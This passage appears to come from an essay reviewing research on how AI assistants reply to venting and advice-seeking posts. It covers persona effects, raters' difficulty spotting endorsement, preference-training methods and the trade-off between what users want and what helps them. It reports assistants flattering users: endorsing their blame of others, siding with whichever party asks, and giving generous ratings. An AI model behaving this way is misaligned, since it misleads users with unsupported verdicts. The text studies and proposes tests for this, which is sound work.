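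Replies to venting posts were more soothing than replies to advice-seeking posts by 0.58 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average reply to a venting post would be more soothing than about 72% of replies to advice-seeking posts. The model therefore picked up some difference between the posts without being given a label, but it may not have recognised their purpose. Chi and colleagues compared posts by people who had used both kinds of forum and found more distress and all-or-nothing language in the venting posts. The model may simply have responded to that.

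Replies to venting posts were also 0.31 SD more endorsing than replies to advice-seeking posts. Adjusting for the post's length, negative emotion, conflict with other people and topic reduced the difference to 0.23 SD. Mostly different people wrote the two kinds of post in this sample, so the comparison does not prove that the purpose caused the difference.

The persona experiment gives stronger evidence of cause, because every post received all three replies.

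| Persona, compared with none | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 SD | −0.08 SD | +0.21 SD |
| Therapist | +0.48 SD | +0.22 SD | −0.10 SD |

The friend and therapist personas both made the model more soothing, but the friend persona made it endorse the user's side more, while the therapist persona made it do so less. The gap in endorsement between the two personas was 0.19 SD larger when users vented than when they asked for advice. An assistant told to behave like a friend may therefore endorse the user's side most when users are complaining about someone else.

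The extra endorsement came mainly from agreement about other people's motives and about who was to blame, not from more emotional language. This agreement often had a measured tone, so a reply can look sensible while stating as fact something the assistant has no way of knowing.

### What ordinary raters miss

Chi and colleagues then asked 94 American adults to judge replies to 30 of the posts, with about three people rating each reply. They compared the majority's judgements with those made by two annotators from a university counselling programme, counting only cases where both annotators agreed.

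| Behaviour | Noticed by ordinary raters when present | Correctly marked absent |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

The 60% is 18 of 30 instances, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%, so the sample is too small to show that ordinary people are worse at noticing endorsement than reframing. The trained annotators also found endorsement hard to judge, with a kappa of 0.40 compared with 0.69 for reframing and 0.80 for soothing, so part of the difficulty lies in the concept.

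The helpfulness ratings are more troubling for anyone who collects preference data. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend's replies averaged 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78, a difference well within the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. The raters judged replies to other people's troubles, and people might react differently to replies about their own.

Sorting preference data by act would not solve this problem. Suppose a developer groups all the comparisons for venting and tells raters that the senders want comfort. The raters will probably choose a soothing reply over a list of tips, as they should. But if two replies are equally soothing and only one calls the manager spiteful, the raters may choose almost at random. The reward model will give both replies about the same score, so training will not discourage the accusation, and may even encourage it if raters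 slightly favour the accusing reply.

Asking ordinary raters to screen out endorsement would help only somewhat. Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies endorse the user's account, and the rates in the table apply to whole replies. The raters would flag 180 of those 300 and 98 of the other 700. Removing the flagged replies would leave 722, of which 120 endorse the user's account. The share of endorsing replies would fall from 30% to 17%.

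A developer could instead ask people who know what the sender wanted to judge the comfort, and trained annotators or models to judge the endorsement. In the study, each model's agreement with the trained annotators' average was 0.63 to 0.65 for endorsement. That is high enough to be useful, although Chi and colleagues warn that model judges may share blind spots with the model whose replies they judge.

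### When the user asks for a verdict

If a user is venting and the assistant tells them that their manager doesn't respect them, it gives a verdict they didn't ask for. If the user adds "Was she right?", they are asking for a verdict, and the risk is that the assistant's answer will be sycophantic.

Some evidence suggests that support systems side with users too readily. The counsellors in Yang and colleagues' study said that some systems took the seeker's side so strongly that they could reinforce a one-sided view. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar worry among Reddit users during ChatGPT's first year, though many of them also valued its reassurance. Neither these two studies nor Chi and colleagues' study isolated requests for a verdict, so they don't show how much an explicit request changes the assistant's answer.

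A tester could measure how often an assistant sides with whoever is asking by having each side of a quarrel describe the same facts and ask who was right. For example, the employee complains that the manager rewrote the report, and the manager complains about having to rewrite it. Suppose the assistant supports the employee in 70% of the quarrels when the employee asks, and the manager in 60% when the manager asks. These add up to 130%, so it must have supported both sides in at least 30% of the quarrels. An assistant could avoid supporting both sides by judging consistently or by saying that it can't tell who was right.

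To test an assistant's verdicts on work, the tester needs reports of known quality, perhaps ranked by experienced editors, to see whether the assistant's ratings follow the ranking. Checking only that the verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the report would miss an assistant that gives every report a generous eight out of ten. Such ratings would be useless to someone who wanted to know whether their report was any good.

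### Inferring the purpose during training

A developer can train a system to infer what each user intended instead of sorting comparisons by hand. Wang and colleagues do this with A-IPO. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

1. A language model breaks the user's message into smaller questions. The system adds relevant information from Wikipedia and keeps only statements that pass a fact-check.
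2. An "intention module", trained on labelled examples, estimates how likely each possible intent is.
3. During preference training, replies that are closer to the inferred intent receive a bonus.

The bonus appears in the reward formula as

r′(x, y, I) = r(x, y, I) + λ sim(y, I).

Here x is the message, y is a reply, I is the inferred intent and r is the usual reward. The similarity between reply and intent is sim(y, I), and λ is its weight. Another term in the training objective penalises the module for moving too far from a starting assumption about how common each intent is.

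In the earlier example with 1,000 senders, the sympathetic reply's reward was 0.49 higher than the advice's, so it would win 62% of comparisons. Suppose the module infers that one sender wants advice, the advice is closer to that intent by 0.6, and λ is 2. The bonus shifts the gap by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in favour of advice, to −0.71, and the sympathetic reply's predicted chance of winning falls to 33%. If the sender was actually venting, the bonus makes the prediction less accurate.

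Wang and colleagues prove that the bonus widens the gap between the preferred and rejected replies, but only when the preferred reply is closer to the inferred intent. Whether that condition holds depends on how accurately the module infers intent, which only experiments can show. Their experiments used two small, old models and three datasets. The table gives the share of comparisons won on Real-Pref, a dataset about cultural, regional and community preferences.

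| Method | GPT2-Large | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 43.3% | 29.7% |
| DPO | 58.6% | 31.9% |
| A-IPO with the same average intent for every message | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| A-IPO without the similarity bonus | 62.1% | 40.2% |
| Full A-IPO | 68.1% | 41.6% |

The largest gain that Wang and colleagues highlight, 24.8 percentage points, is over a model with no preference training. The gain over DPO is nearly 10 points for both models. The third row shows how much of that gain depends on inferring a separate intent for each message. Replacing the inferred intents with one average intent removes the whole advantage over DPO for GPT2-Large but only 2.9 of the 9.7 points for Pythia, so most of Pythia's improvement must come from something else in the method.

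The intents in these datasets are also quite different from speech acts. In one example, someone asks which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease, and the model is supposed to infer a cultural context from the name alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken guesses about intent could reinforce stereotypes. Another dataset contains prompts designed to trick the model. These experiments don't show that inferring whether someone is venting would produce similar gains, especially in a large model that can already recognise many indirect purposes. A developer could keep the method but replace the intents with speech acts, using what senders say they wanted as the labels.

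### What people want and what is good for them

The main objection to fitting replies to speech acts is that a speech act shows at most what someone is seeking, which may not be good for them. Someone who complains about their manager every evening may want sympathy each time but be better off looking for another job.

*Sense or sensibility?* makes this objection more concrete by citing earlier work suggesting that comfort relieves distress for a while, whereas a new perspective may help people recover in the longer term. If so, people's preference for comfort would be a poor guide to what helps them recover. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* also reports that support offering a new perspective can reduce distress, while emotional support may do no more than silence. However, the evidence is mixed, including in the studies that *Sense or sensibility?*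 cites.

The best kind of support may also depend on how long the problem has lasted. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* describes a 1986 proposal by Jacobsen that people need emotional support in a sudden crisis, help with rethinking things during a transition, and practical help when excessive demands have become chronic. On this view, "again" may be the most important word in "My manager rewrote my whole report again", because it suggests a recurring problem. If the rewriting happens every month, helping the user to stop it could do more good than offering more sympathy, whichever speech act the user is performing.

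Even a clear request can be hard to answer well. Horowitz and colleagues imagine a very overweight client who asks his therapist to call him "Tiny", as everyone else does. Agreeing might help him feel accepted, but it could also frustrate his wish to be respected as an adult. They suggest discussing what the name means to him. Labelling the speech act as a request would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the therapist should hesitate.

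Supporters of act labels can reply that a rule may state what an act calls for separately from the limits on the response. For example, an entry for venting could call for acknowledgement but forbid the assistant to present guesses about the manager's motives as facts. The label would then determine the main purpose of the response, but the user's wishes would not override the limits.

Chi and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant could follow such a rule. Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated across the replies, with a correlation of 0.04, and the therapist persona increased soothing while reducing endorsement. Comforting people therefore doesn't require taking their side. But endorsement is sometimes right. If an employer has plainly withheld someone's wages, refusing to call it unfair would be false neutrality. The limit should apply only to claims that the evidence doesn't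 support.

This reply works better for some limits than for others. A rule against inventing the manager's motives needs no theory of what is good for the user, because the claim may be false, but a rule that the assistant should encourage people to see their troubles differently does, and the developer could be wrong about a particular person. Chi and colleagues measured what the model wrote, not whether people later felt better or behaved differently, so they can't show that the therapist's extra reframing did any good. Developers therefore have a stronger case for strict limits on accuracy and danger than for limits based on a user's supposed long-term interests. Where only those interests are at stake, the assistant can offer another perspective and let the user decline it.

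### Acts compared with topics

None of these experiments tests whether act labels predict the preferred reply better than task labels do. Horowitz showed that a matching reply is more satisfying, and *Sense or sensibility?* showed that preferences vary with emotion, but neither compared acts with topics. Wang and colleagues compared inferred intents with an average intent, not with task labels.

Chi and colleagues come closest, because the difference in endorsement between venting and advice-seeking persisted after they adjusted for topic. The act label therefore contained information that their topic groups did not. But it predicted what GPT-5.6 wrote, which may not be what the people who posted would have liked. The researchers already have both kinds of label for the same posts. If the people who wrote those posts also chose between replies, researchers could use their choices to compare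 act and topic labels directly.
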